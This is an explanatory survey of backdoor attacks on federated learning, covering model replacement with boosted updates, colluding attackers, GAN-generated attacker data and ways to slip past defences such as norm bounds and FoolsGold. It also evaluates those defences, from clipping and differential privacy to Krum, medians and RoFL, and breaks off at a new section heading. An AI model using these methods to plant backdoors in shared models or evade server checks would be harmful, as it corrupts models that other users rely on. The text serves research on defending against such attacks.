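# Colluding attackers and attacker-generated data in federated backdoor attacks, and how norm bounding and other defences limit them

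## Federated learning and the single-attacker backdoor

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, or client, keeps its own examples, trains a copy of the model on them and sends a central server only the change in the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed this arrangement for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that would make good training data but are often too private to upload. By 2021, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google was using it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank, a Chinese online bank, for predicting credit risk.

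This kind of privacy weakens security because the server never sees the training data, so it cannot check that a client trained on honest data, or trained at all. A malicious client can use its update to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave on a certain kind of input but work normally otherwise. The formula the server uses to combine updates largely determines how much one client can achieve this way, and what changes when several clients work together or when the attacker lacks suitable data.

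### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, and much of the research on federated backdoors still assumes it. A round starts with the server holding a global model, which for present purposes is a long list of numbers, wₜ. The server draws a random subset of the clients and sends them wₜ. Every client in the subset runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data, which leaves it with a slightly different list of numbers, and subtracts wₜ from the result. The difference, Δₖ, is client k's update. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of training examples nₖ, and adds the average to the old model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the step as

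wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σ nₖΔₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

where both sums run over the clients in the round. The server learning rate η sets how much of the average the server applies. With η = 1 the new global model is simply the weighted average of the clients' local models.

The weights create a minor vulnerability because clients report nₖ themselves. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a compromised client can gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) had already weighted all clients equally for the same reason in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*.

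### Triggers, and how to measure a backdoor

A trigger is the pattern or feature that makes a backdoored model give the attacker's chosen output. The simplest kind is a patch. In *BadNets* (2017), one trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of a traffic sign. The poisoned training data taught the model to read stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

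A semantic trigger is a feature that is already part of the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds while still recognising other cars. Someone has to put a patch in front of the camera or into the image file, but any photo of a green car triggers the green-car backdoor. An attacker can choose a rarer feature to have more control over when the backdoor activates. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the trigger is a pair of black sunglasses, which an image-editing model adds to people in the training photos.

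Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attacker wants both to be high, since a visible drop in main-task accuracy could reveal the tampering.

Leaving out the target class matters because images that already belong to it count as successes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with "bird" as the target. Their comparison attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds. Another problem is that examples of semantic triggers are scarce. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 pictures of green cars. The researchers gave 27 of them to the attacker and computed backdoor accuracy (their name for ASR) on 1,000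 rotated and cropped versions of the other three, so even a score near 100% reflects only three original pictures.

### Model replacement

The obvious attack, mixing mislabelled examples into one client's training data and otherwise following the protocol, hardly works because averaging dilutes the update. If 30 clients with equal weights take part, the attacker's update enters the new model at a thirtieth of its size, along with 29 updates from clients that aren't training the backdoor. Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, cancels this dilution by scaling up the attacker's update before sending it to the server.

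The attacker receives wₜ from the server like everybody else and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, until it has a model w* that does both jobs. It then sends β(w* − wₜ) in place of the plain difference. The boost factor β is the inverse of the weight that the server will give the update. If the attacker is client 1,

β = (Σ nₖ) / (η n₁)

Put this into the FedAvg formula and the boost cancels the weight. The old model wₜ drops out, leaving w* plus whatever the honest clients contributed. With 30 equally weighted clients and η = 1, which are the sample size and server rate in Sun and colleagues' experiments, β is 30 and

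wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/30) · [30(w* − wₜ) + Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₀] = w* + (1/30) · (Δ₂ + … + Δ₃₀)

Suppose one parameter is 2.0 in the global model and 2.6 in the backdoored one, and each of the 29 honest clients would raise it by 0.01. Without the boost, the attacker contributes 0.6, the average change is 0.89/30, or about 0.03, and the parameter ends the round at 2.03. With the boost, the attacker contributes 18, the average change is 18.29/30, or about 0.61, and the parameter ends the round at 2.61.

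The leftover term is small late in training, when the honest clients' updates reflect the quirks of their own data and mostly cancel. Early on, the clients are all learning the same patterns, so their updates point the same way and the sum overwrites the backdoor. In a word-prediction model trained for 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors from the very early rounds faded quickly, while those from after round 1,000 tended to last.

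Comparing boost factors across papers requires some care because servers can weight updates differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server gives each update a weight of η/n, where n counts all participants, not only those in the round. With η = 1 and 100 participants, ten of them drawn per round, each update had a weight of 1/100, so the boost factor that made boost times weight equal 1 was 100 rather than 10.

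With that boost factor, one malicious participant raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in a single round without changing main-task accuracy. Poisoned data without the boost failed to introduce the backdoor. The backdoor then faded, but more slowly when the trigger was cars in front of vertically striped walls than when it was green cars. The researchers guess that green cars look more like the honest participants' images, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. The boost also didn't need to be exact. On the word-prediction task, factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, so a defence that only prevents complete model replacement may not prevent the backdoor.

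Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker controls exactly one client out of 10 or 100. It also multiplies by the inverse of the client's weight, but it boosts only the malicious component of the update, while model replacement boosts the whole update. The goal is narrower too. In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to classify one particular image of a sandal, from the Fashion-MNIST clothing set, as a sneaker. With all ten clients participating in every round, the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer after the third round. The attack has no trigger in the usual sense, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that such an attacker has to take part in every round to maintain the effect.

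A boosted update is conspicuous. In the example above, it is 30 times as long as the plain difference, and a server that caps the size of every update (norm bounding) removes much of the boost. However, the server may not be able to tell which client sent it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes secure aggregation, in which each pair of clients agrees on random masks that cancel when the server adds up the updates, so the server sees only their sum. This also protects attackers, because a server that cannot see individual updates is less able to detect malicious ones, as *CQSA* (2026) notes.

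### Who takes part, and when

Model replacement in its basic form needs only one attacker, which is much of its appeal, but that attacker needs suitable data. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker holds both backdoor examples and ordinary examples from the true distribution, and they note that the ordinary examples may be hard to obtain in practice. For the pixel-pattern trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop the model from classifying most inputs as birds. That is two-fifths of the training set divided among their 100 participants. They also gave only the attacker pictures with the semantic trigger. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest participants hold similar pictures, but the backdoor fades faster.

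The server also decides which rounds the attacker takes part in. Experiments model this in two ways. Under fixed-frequency participation, one attacker takes part every f rounds. Under random participation, the server selects clients at random, so the number of attackers varies from round to round. To compare the two, Sun and colleagues set f to the inverse of the expected number of attackers per round. With 30 clients a round, an attacker share of 3.3% then means one attacker in every round, and a share of 0.33% means one in every tenth round. Random selection at 3.3% also averages one attacker per round, but roughly 37% of rounds would contain none and 26% would contain two or more.

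Sun and colleagues found that the two schedules gave similar results, with the fixed one slightly more effective. They used the fixed schedule for most of their tests because it favours the attacker and makes it clear when an attack happens. It can mislead readers, though, because the single attacker who appears in every round represents more than 110 compromised users out of the 3,383 in the dataset.

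How realistic such a share is depends on who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones and other personal devices. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put typical populations at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds of training. They expect a given device to take part in a task about once, if at all. With ten million devices and 1,000 per round, a device would appear on average once over 10,000 rounds and 0.05 times over 500 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that users' devices keep updating a model after deployment, so an attacker's chances accumulate over the model's lifetime, and that one success may be enough. Still, an attacker who wants to be present every tenth round needs many phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that some published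 attacks assume control of up to 25% of clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million devices.

In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are between two and about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes each as taking part in the entire training process. One dishonest hospital among ten would take part in every round with a weight of about a tenth, which is close to Bhagoji and colleagues' set-up. But Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks through manipulated updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These reasons concern motive and access. Averaging itself gives a lone attacker more influence among ten hospitals than among ten million phones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image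 experiment, with 100 participants and ten per round, falls between these two settings and matches neither well.

### Several attackers, or an attacker without data

Wen and colleagues name two variants that relax the basic attack's assumptions: collusion between several users, and generating additional data for the attacker. In the simplest form of collusion, the attackers split the boosted update. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers selected in the same round coordinate and divide it evenly, so three attackers among 30 clients would each send 10(w* − wₜ) and the server would arrive at the same model as before. Each update is then a third as long, so a limit on update size cuts less from it. An attacker with too few examples can try to generate more. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which the malicious client uses the shared model to help train a generative adversarial network,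 a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce imitations that the other cannot tell from real examples. The client obtains images that mimic other participants' data, which it has never seen.

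## How norm bounding limits a single attacker

Model replacement works because a FedAvg server accepts client updates of any size. With norm bounding, the server sets a threshold M and allows no update with a norm above M into the average. It can do this without knowing the trigger, the target class or which client is malicious. The amount of protection depends on M and on what the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

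### The clipping rule

The length of an update is its Euclidean norm, written ‖Δ‖₂. To compute it, square every number in the update, add the squares and take the square root, so an update consisting of the numbers 3 and 4 has length 5. Clipping divides each client's update by a factor that depends on its length:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖₂ / M)

If the update is no longer than M, the factor is 1 and nothing changes. If it is longer, every number in it shrinks in the same proportion until the length is exactly M. With M = 2, the update (3, 4) becomes (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction as before. The server then averages the clipped updates. For n equally weighted clients, the whole round is

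wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/n) · Σ Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖₂ / M)

Sun and colleagues' formula leaves out the division by n, the number of clients, so it sums the clipped updates instead of averaging them. With 30 clients, this would move the model 30 times too far in every round. The omission is presumably a slip, because their figures for how much the attacker can change the model are only correct if the server averages.

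Instead of clipping updates longer than M, a server could reject them. Sun and colleagues start with this rule, then assume that the attacker knows M. Such an attacker never sends an update longer than M, so the attack has the same effect under either rule. The assumption favours the attacker, because one that doesn't know M may have its whole update rejected, while clipping would only shorten the update to length M. Rejection also discards any honest update longer than M, while clipping keeps a shortened version.

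### How far one attacker can move the model

The boosted update β(w* − wₜ) has length β‖w* − wₜ‖₂. For it to pass the server unclipped, that length can be at most M, so

‖w* − wₜ‖₂ ≤ M/β

The attacker can still boost its update, but only if its backdoored model lies within M/β of the current global model. A smaller boost factor doesn't get around this limit, because the server multiplies each update by η/n. An update of length M therefore moves the global model by at most ηM/n, which equals M/β when the weights are equal.

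In Sun and colleagues' set-up, β is 30, so bounds of 3, 5 and 10 limit the attacker's update to a norm of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 before boosting, which are the values they report. In the one-parameter example of the previous section, a bound of 3 reduces the attacker's update from 18 to 3 and does not change the honest clients' updates of 0.01 each. The average change is then 3.29/30, or about 0.11, and the parameter ends the round at 2.11 instead of 2.61.

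An attacker who knows the bound can use projected gradient descent to look for the best backdoored model inside the permitted region. In the version that Sun and colleagues test, the attacker trains for a while, pulls the model back to within M/β of wₜ if it has moved farther away, and repeats this several times before boosting. The bound limits each round separately, so an attacker who returns in the next round can push the model again from its new position, although the honest clients will have been pushing it too.

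### The test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each of their 3,383 clients holds about 100 images of digits written by one person, so the data differ from client to client as real users' data would. The model is a small five-layer image classifier, and each selected client trains it for five passes over its own digits.

The attacker picks some of the writers and tries to make the model read their 7s as 1s, without adding a patch to the images. Each chosen writer is one "backdoor task", and 30 tasks come to about 300 images. Honest clients may hold correctly labelled copies of the same images, which makes the test harder for the attacker than if only the attacker had examples of the target.

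*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that, with one attacker in every round, a norm bound of 3 cut backdoor accuracy from 89% to 5% and hardly affected main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 was not enough by itself. Main-task accuracy held up because 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. The attacker could still send a longer update than almost anyone else, but the attack failed because one update of length 3 among 30 has little effect on the model.

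The same bound M is also less effective against a backdoor that targets fewer people's handwriting. Sun and colleagues found this at a bound of 10 when they compared attacks with 10, 20, 30 and 50 target writers. They give two reasons why more target writers make the backdoor harder to plant: a model of fixed size has trouble learning many exceptions without getting worse at its main task, and honest clients' correctly labelled 7s undo some of the damage.

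### Choosing the bound

The bound of 3 is specific to this experiment, because the length of honest updates depends on the model, the training settings and the data. Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing M. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *RoFL* on two tasks. One uses handwritten digits again, with the same numbers of clients but a different network. The other uses CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of whom 40 take part in each round.

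In the first experiments, a single attacker acted only once, in the fifth round, when the model was already accurate. Without a bound, it planted the backdoor in that round by multiplying its update by 30 on the digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. A bound of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this, even against three kinds of attack designed to account for the bound. An attacker who took part in every round was harder to stop. Without a bound, it kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Preventing the backdoor required a bound of 1 on the digits and again 5 on CIFAR-10. These bounds barely reduced main-task accuracy.

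A bound can be too loose or too tight. At 10 on the digits and 30 on CIFAR-10, the attacker could boost its update, and the choice among the three attacks began to matter. At 0.1 and 1, honest clients had to shrink their updates so much that training slowed. The useful range is close to the length of honest updates. That length usually falls as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds becomes looser relative to honest updates.

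Lycklama and colleagues therefore have the server set a new bound each round by multiplying the median length of that round's updates by a constant r. They use the median because one client can raise the mean without limit by sending an enormous update, while the median remains reliable as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Without the multiplier, the bound would exclude half of all updates. With r = 1.5, the rule stopped the attacks without slowing training. The bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, well below the fixed values that had also worked. The server still has to tune r, but the right value varies less from model to model than it does for M.

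*Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter rule. It sets M in every round to the length of the shortest update the server receives, so that all updates have equal length when the server averages them. The bound changes between rounds, also because updates shrink during training. An attacker can't raise it by sending a large update, since one short honest update keeps it low. But any client can lower it, so a saboteur could halt training by sending an update close to zero, which would shrink all the others to the same length. The median rule would prevent this.

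### Common and rare targets

Yet in Aramoon and colleagues' experiments, this strict rule failed to stop model replacement with boosted updates, with or without a little added noise. They trained classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers. The trigger was a white square covering about 9% of the image, meant to make the classifier read an 80 km/h sign as 50 km/h, or a 6 as a 1.

Their explanation is that honest clients' updates counteract a backdoor that turns ordinary 7s into 1s, because it contradicts those clients' data. But no honest client has pictures with a white square in the corner, so no honest client's data contradict the rule that the square means "1". On this view, Sun and colleagues tested norm bounding on a comparatively easy case.

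Lycklama and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by varying the target. They distinguish prototypical targets, which resemble inputs common in the honest clients' data, from tail targets, which are rare there. On the digits, the prototypical target is 7s in general and the tail target is 7s in the European style. On CIFAR-10, the prototypical target is green cars and the tail target is planes in Southwest Airlines livery, which the original dataset doesn't contain. Green cars are an odd choice of prototypical target because CIFAR-10 contains so few of them, so the comparison there is really between a rare target and an absent one.

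Under the median-based bound, an attacker with one client in every round never got the prototypical backdoors above 10%. The tail backdoors reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who acted only once failed with both kinds of backdoor. Without a bound, a single attack on the European-style 7s left a backdoor that lasted at least 200 rounds, while the backdoor for ordinary 7s almost disappeared within a few rounds.

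The bound does so little against repeated attacks on rare inputs because those attacks hardly need the boost. A client that trained on mislabelled tail examples without manipulating its update still reached at least half the backdoor accuracy of the manipulated attack. A large network learns unusual examples by memorising them, and if no other client trains on similar examples, small updates in the same direction add up. Lycklama and colleagues tested an extreme case, images of pure random noise, which the model learned to label almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. They also stamped a pixel pattern on the prototypical targets, which turns common images into rare ones. Under the bound, this raised backdoor accuracy by more than 85% on the digits and by 25% on CIFAR-10, which fits Aramoon and colleagues' finding that a patch defeats norm bounding.

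Lowering M to fix this would also make it harder for the model to learn from honest users with unusual data. Lycklama and colleagues consider the weakness tolerable for large populations of phones, where an attacker would need more than 1% of all clients to take part so persistently. That argument is weaker for cross-silo learning among a few hospitals.

### Bounding updates the server cannot see

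Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure or clip individual updates. It can ask clients to clip their own, but an attacker will ignore the request. The server can still use the median rule without verifying the lengths that clients report, because a minority of false reports can't move the median far. But it does need to verify that each hidden update is within the bound.

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, solves this with cryptographic commitments and proofs. For every number in its update, a client sends a commitment, which hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. Commitments of this kind can be added together, so the server can combine those of all clients and recover only the total. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that a statement about the hidden numbers is true without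 learning anything else about them.

When the limit is on individual numbers, the client proves that each one lies in the permitted range. When the limit is on the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than M². It still needs the range proofs because the cryptography uses modular arithmetic, in which large values wrap around, so an attacker could otherwise choose a number so large that the sum of squares comes out small. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client. The server also checks that the clients' masks cancel, since a malicious client could corrupt the total with inconsistent masks.

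Proving the length of an update takes a lot of computing time and bandwidth. For an update of about 262,000 numbers, the proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one, and each client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. For a CIFAR-10 model of similar size, Lycklama and colleagues estimate that a round would take 2,250 seconds, compared with 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone. They reduced this to 208 seconds by training only 40,000 numbers and using a fixed formula to compute the full model from them, but main-task accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

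If the server limits individual numbers rather than the overall length, it can save time with spot checks, asking for proofs about a random sample after the clients have committed. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must break the limit in at least 0.5% of the numbers. A sample of roughly 3,700 then misses the violation less than once in a hundred million times, however large the model is. With this method, rounds on the CIFAR-10 model took 131 seconds, and accuracy was 85%. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, which was already slow to train, the time per round rose by only about a quarter, from 881 to 1,114 seconds. The clients still had to send about 25 times as much data.

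Spot checks limit the size of each number in an update, but the backdoor experiments limited the update's overall length. Their results don't automatically carry over, because in a model with 262,000 parameters, an update can keep every number below some limit B and still have a length of up to 512 times B. Spot checks can't enforce a limit on length, because a single number outside the range can make the sum of squares wrap around.

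*Meta Federated Learning* avoids the proofs by having the server draw several groups of clients, called cohorts, in each round and run secure aggregation separately for each one. The server receives one combined update per cohort and can clip it like an ordinary update. It still can't see individual clients' updates, so it can't bound them. An attacker can therefore boost its update enough to dominate its cohort's combined update before the server clips it. With 15 cohorts and η = 1, that attacker can move the global model by up to M/15, where M now limits a cohort's average.

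Averages vary less than individual updates, which makes outliers easier to spot. If P is the number of clients, c the size of a cohort and σ² the variance of one parameter across individual updates, the variance across cohort averages is

(σ²/c) · (P − c)/(P − 1)

For the 150 clients in the traffic-sign experiment and cohorts of five, this is about a fifth of σ². All six defences that Aramoon and colleagues tried, including norm bounding, let fewer attacks through with cohorts than without. But their comparison held the number of malicious items reaching the server constant. With 15 cohorts of five, an attacker competes with 74 honest clients instead of the 14 it would face in ordinary federated learning with 15 clients, and this difference must account for some of the improvement.

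### Adding noise

Clipping limits how hard one client can push. A server can go further and add random noise to the model, so that small pushes partly disappear in it. The idea comes from differential privacy, which is a guarantee about how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one contributor. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs,

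P[output(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[output(D′) ∈ A] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less a single record can change the result, whether it belongs to an honest person or an attacker. When the procedure protects whole clients instead of records, the datasets being compared differ in one client.

Weak differential privacy clips updates and adds noise, as differential privacy does, but doesn't guarantee privacy. Sun and colleagues clipped updates to a norm of 5, which had not been enough in their earlier test, and added independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise reduced the backdoor further and did little harm to the main task. It isn't clear how much noise they used. The text gives 0.025 as the variance, but the figure labels the same number σ, the usual symbol for the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.158, more than six times 0.025.

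The privacy is weak because privacy loss accumulates over rounds. Naseri and colleagues explain that a loss of ε in every round adds up to as much as rε after r rounds, and weak differential privacy does not account for this total. In one of their tests, an attacker tried to tell whether a given record was in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-100, weak differential privacy lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 75% to 71%.

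They asked whether adding noise with a formal privacy guarantee would also stop backdoors, and compared two versions. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates, adds noise to their average and tracks the cumulative privacy loss. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise while it trains on its own data. The main test again used EMNIST, with 2,400 clients and 24 in each round, including one attacker. The trigger was a single white pixel in the bottom right corner, meant to make the model classify any digit as 0.

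| Defence on EMNIST | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Norm bound 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Weak differential privacy (bound 5 plus noise) | 16% | about 90% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that central and local differential privacy both defend better than norm bounding and weak differential privacy, and in their introduction they describe the loss of accuracy as limited. The EMNIST results in the table don't support this. Their main comparison uses the bound of 5, which left backdoor accuracy at 37%. Compared with the bound of 3, central differential privacy lowers backdoor accuracy by one more percentage point, but it also lowers main-task accuracy by about twelve. Local differential privacy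 does worse on both measures. For someone who only wants to stop backdoors, the bound of 3 is the better choice on EMNIST, although it doesn't provide the privacy protection of either method.

The result also complicates the explanation based on triggers, since a bound of 3 stopped a patch that no honest client had in its data. The patch was only one pixel, and the attack ran for 300 rounds on a different dataset from Aramoon and colleagues', so it is hard to say which difference matters. Norm bounding did less well on other tasks. When the attacker tried to get red cars classified as cats on CIFAR-10, a bound of 10 cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26%. In a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, the same bound cut backdoor accuracy for three sentences only from 78–83% to 60–70%. Central differential privacy cut it to 39–50% but also lowered main-task accuracy from about 20% to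 16%. Naseri and colleagues tried only one bound on each of these tasks, so a tighter one might have done better.

Local differential privacy has a more basic problem, because it relies on the attacker to add the noise. When the attackers left it out and everyone else complied, the backdoor became stronger than with no defence, because noisy training limits what honest clients can contribute while the attacker trains freely. Central differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

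None of these experiments rules out a cleverer attack. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof instead. During training, the server clips and adds Gaussian noise to the global model's parameters, rather than the clients' updates. To classify an input, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. A small change to the parameters can shift this vote only slightly, so CRFL can calculate a radius for each test input. If the backdoor's magnitude, meaning the size of the change the attacker made to the training data, is below that radius, the prediction is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the attack.

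The certificate covers single predictions and backdoors of limited size. It guarantees that the attacker didn't change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong. The radius also depends on the number of attackers, the share of their examples that they poisoned and the number of training rounds. The server knows the number of rounds but has to assume the other two values, and the guarantee is valid only if those assumptions hold.

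Noise strong enough to stop an attack can also make the model much less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested *CRFL* against a newer attack, F3BA. The noise that stopped the attack in most rounds also cut the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain FedAvg.

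## Defences that filter, reweight or repair

Norm bounding limits only the length of each update, so a malicious update within the bound gets through. Other defences compare the clients' updates with one another or with an update the server trusts, examine how the submitted models behave, or repair the finished model. All of them rely on assumptions about the attackers, the honest clients or the server's own data, and several of those assumptions can fail when attackers collude or generate data.

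### Distances between updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client that can send anything (a "Byzantine" client) can make any weighted average of the updates take whatever value it chooses. Using only the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose the model has a single parameter and five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. One attacker sends 61 and the other sends 11. The average of all seven numbers is exactly 11, and no point has a smaller total squared distance to them than their average, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

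Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. If at most f of n clients are malicious, the score of client i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖₂²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, each update has three neighbours that count. The update of 1.0 wins with a score of 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09, while the attacker's 11 scores about 292.

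Multi-Krum averages m updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' work. With m = 5, it recovers the honest average of 1.0 in this example. Blanchard and colleagues selected the m updates one at a time, removing each winner before choosing the next. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) score all updates once and average the m with the lowest scores, and they give the first proof that this version is robust.

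Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients in a round and f is the number of attackers among them. This allows at most 3 attackers among 10 clients, or 13 among 30. Random selection can put more attackers than this in a round even when they are a small minority overall. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 10 clients, about 12% of rounds contain more than 3 attackers.

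Krum's proof also assumes that honest clients send similar updates. It treats them as independent draws from one distribution, scattered closely around the true gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With ten clients, three of them attackers, the typical scatter must be less than about a ninth of the gradient's length. Differences between users' data can easily break this condition. Bareilles and colleagues construct an example in which three honest clients send −1, four honest clients send 0 and three attackers send slightly less than 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the middle group than the first three honest clients are, so Multi-Krum with m = 7 keeps all the attackers and drops those three clients. The server then applies an update of about +0.43, although the honest average is −0.43.

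### Medians and trimmed means

Other rules process one parameter at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In the seven-client example, the median is 1.2. Trimming two values from each end leaves 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 1.13. Both results are slightly above the honest average, because the attackers' large values cause the rules to discard the lowest honest ones.

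The trimmed share has to be at least the attackers' share, so attackers must again be a minority. The analysis also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Even then some damage is unavoidable. For loss functions with a single bowl-shaped minimum, Yin and colleagues show that no rule can get the error below the order of

α/√k + 1/√(kn)

where α is the attackers' share, k the number of examples per client and n the number of clients. With 100 clients holding 100 examples each and 10% attackers, both terms equal 0.01. Ignoring constants, the attackers double the smallest achievable error.

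Robust federated aggregation (RFA) works on whole updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all updates. Every client then pulls on the result equally, however far away its update is, so an attacker gains little by boosting an update.

A server can approximate this point by averaging repeatedly. At each step, it weights every client's update by one divided by the update's distance from the current estimate (*FedSECA*, 2024). If three equally weighted clients send 1, 1.2 and 10, the plain average is 4.07. The next three estimates are 2.88, 2.09 and 1.63, approaching the exact answer of 1.2.

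The geometric median doesn't require the server to guess the number of attackers, but the attackers must hold less than half of the total weight. The guarantee also depends on how much honest clients differ. If the attackers' share of the weight is θ, the geometric median is at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times as far from any chosen reference point as the farthest honest update is. This factor is 2.25 when attackers hold 10% of the weight and 6 when they hold 40%.

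All these rules limit how far the combined update can stray from the honest ones. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel point out in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* that the rules' main purpose is to stop attackers from ruining training altogether. A backdoor may need only a small change, within the normal variation between clients.

### Similarity between attackers

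*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence against Sybils, which are fake clients that one attacker can create in any number. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. It assumes that clients working towards the same backdoor send more similar updates than honest clients with different data do.

The server adds up each client's past updates and compares the directions of the totals, concentrating on the parameters that matter most to the model's output. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A client's weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other client. A correction called pardoning protects honest clients who resemble an attacker. It reduces a client's similarity to any other client whose own highest similarity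 is greater. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes them towards 0 or 1. With the standard setting, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose two attackers' totals point 10 degrees apart, and an honest client's total is 80 degrees from one and 90 from the other. The attackers' cosine similarity is 0.985, so each starts with a weight of 0.015 and ends with 0, while the honest client ends with 1. Adding more copies of an attacker doesn't help the attack, because each copy's total is nearly the same as another's.

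A lone attacker's updates have no close match among the other clients' updates, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against small numbers of attackers. Colluding attackers can also try to make their updates look different by adding noise that cancels in the sum. If two attackers both want to send (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their total is unchanged, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.8. Accumulating updates over many rounds can expose noise that averages out, but this offers less protection in a large population of phones, where a client may take part only once. In this example, the noise makes each update about three times as long, so a norm bound would limit it.

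Honest clients with similar data cause the opposite problem. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold still worked when honest clients' data came from the same distribution, because random training batches made their updates differ. But Ozdayi and colleagues found that it could fail in this setting by giving attackers and honest clients nearly the same weight.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

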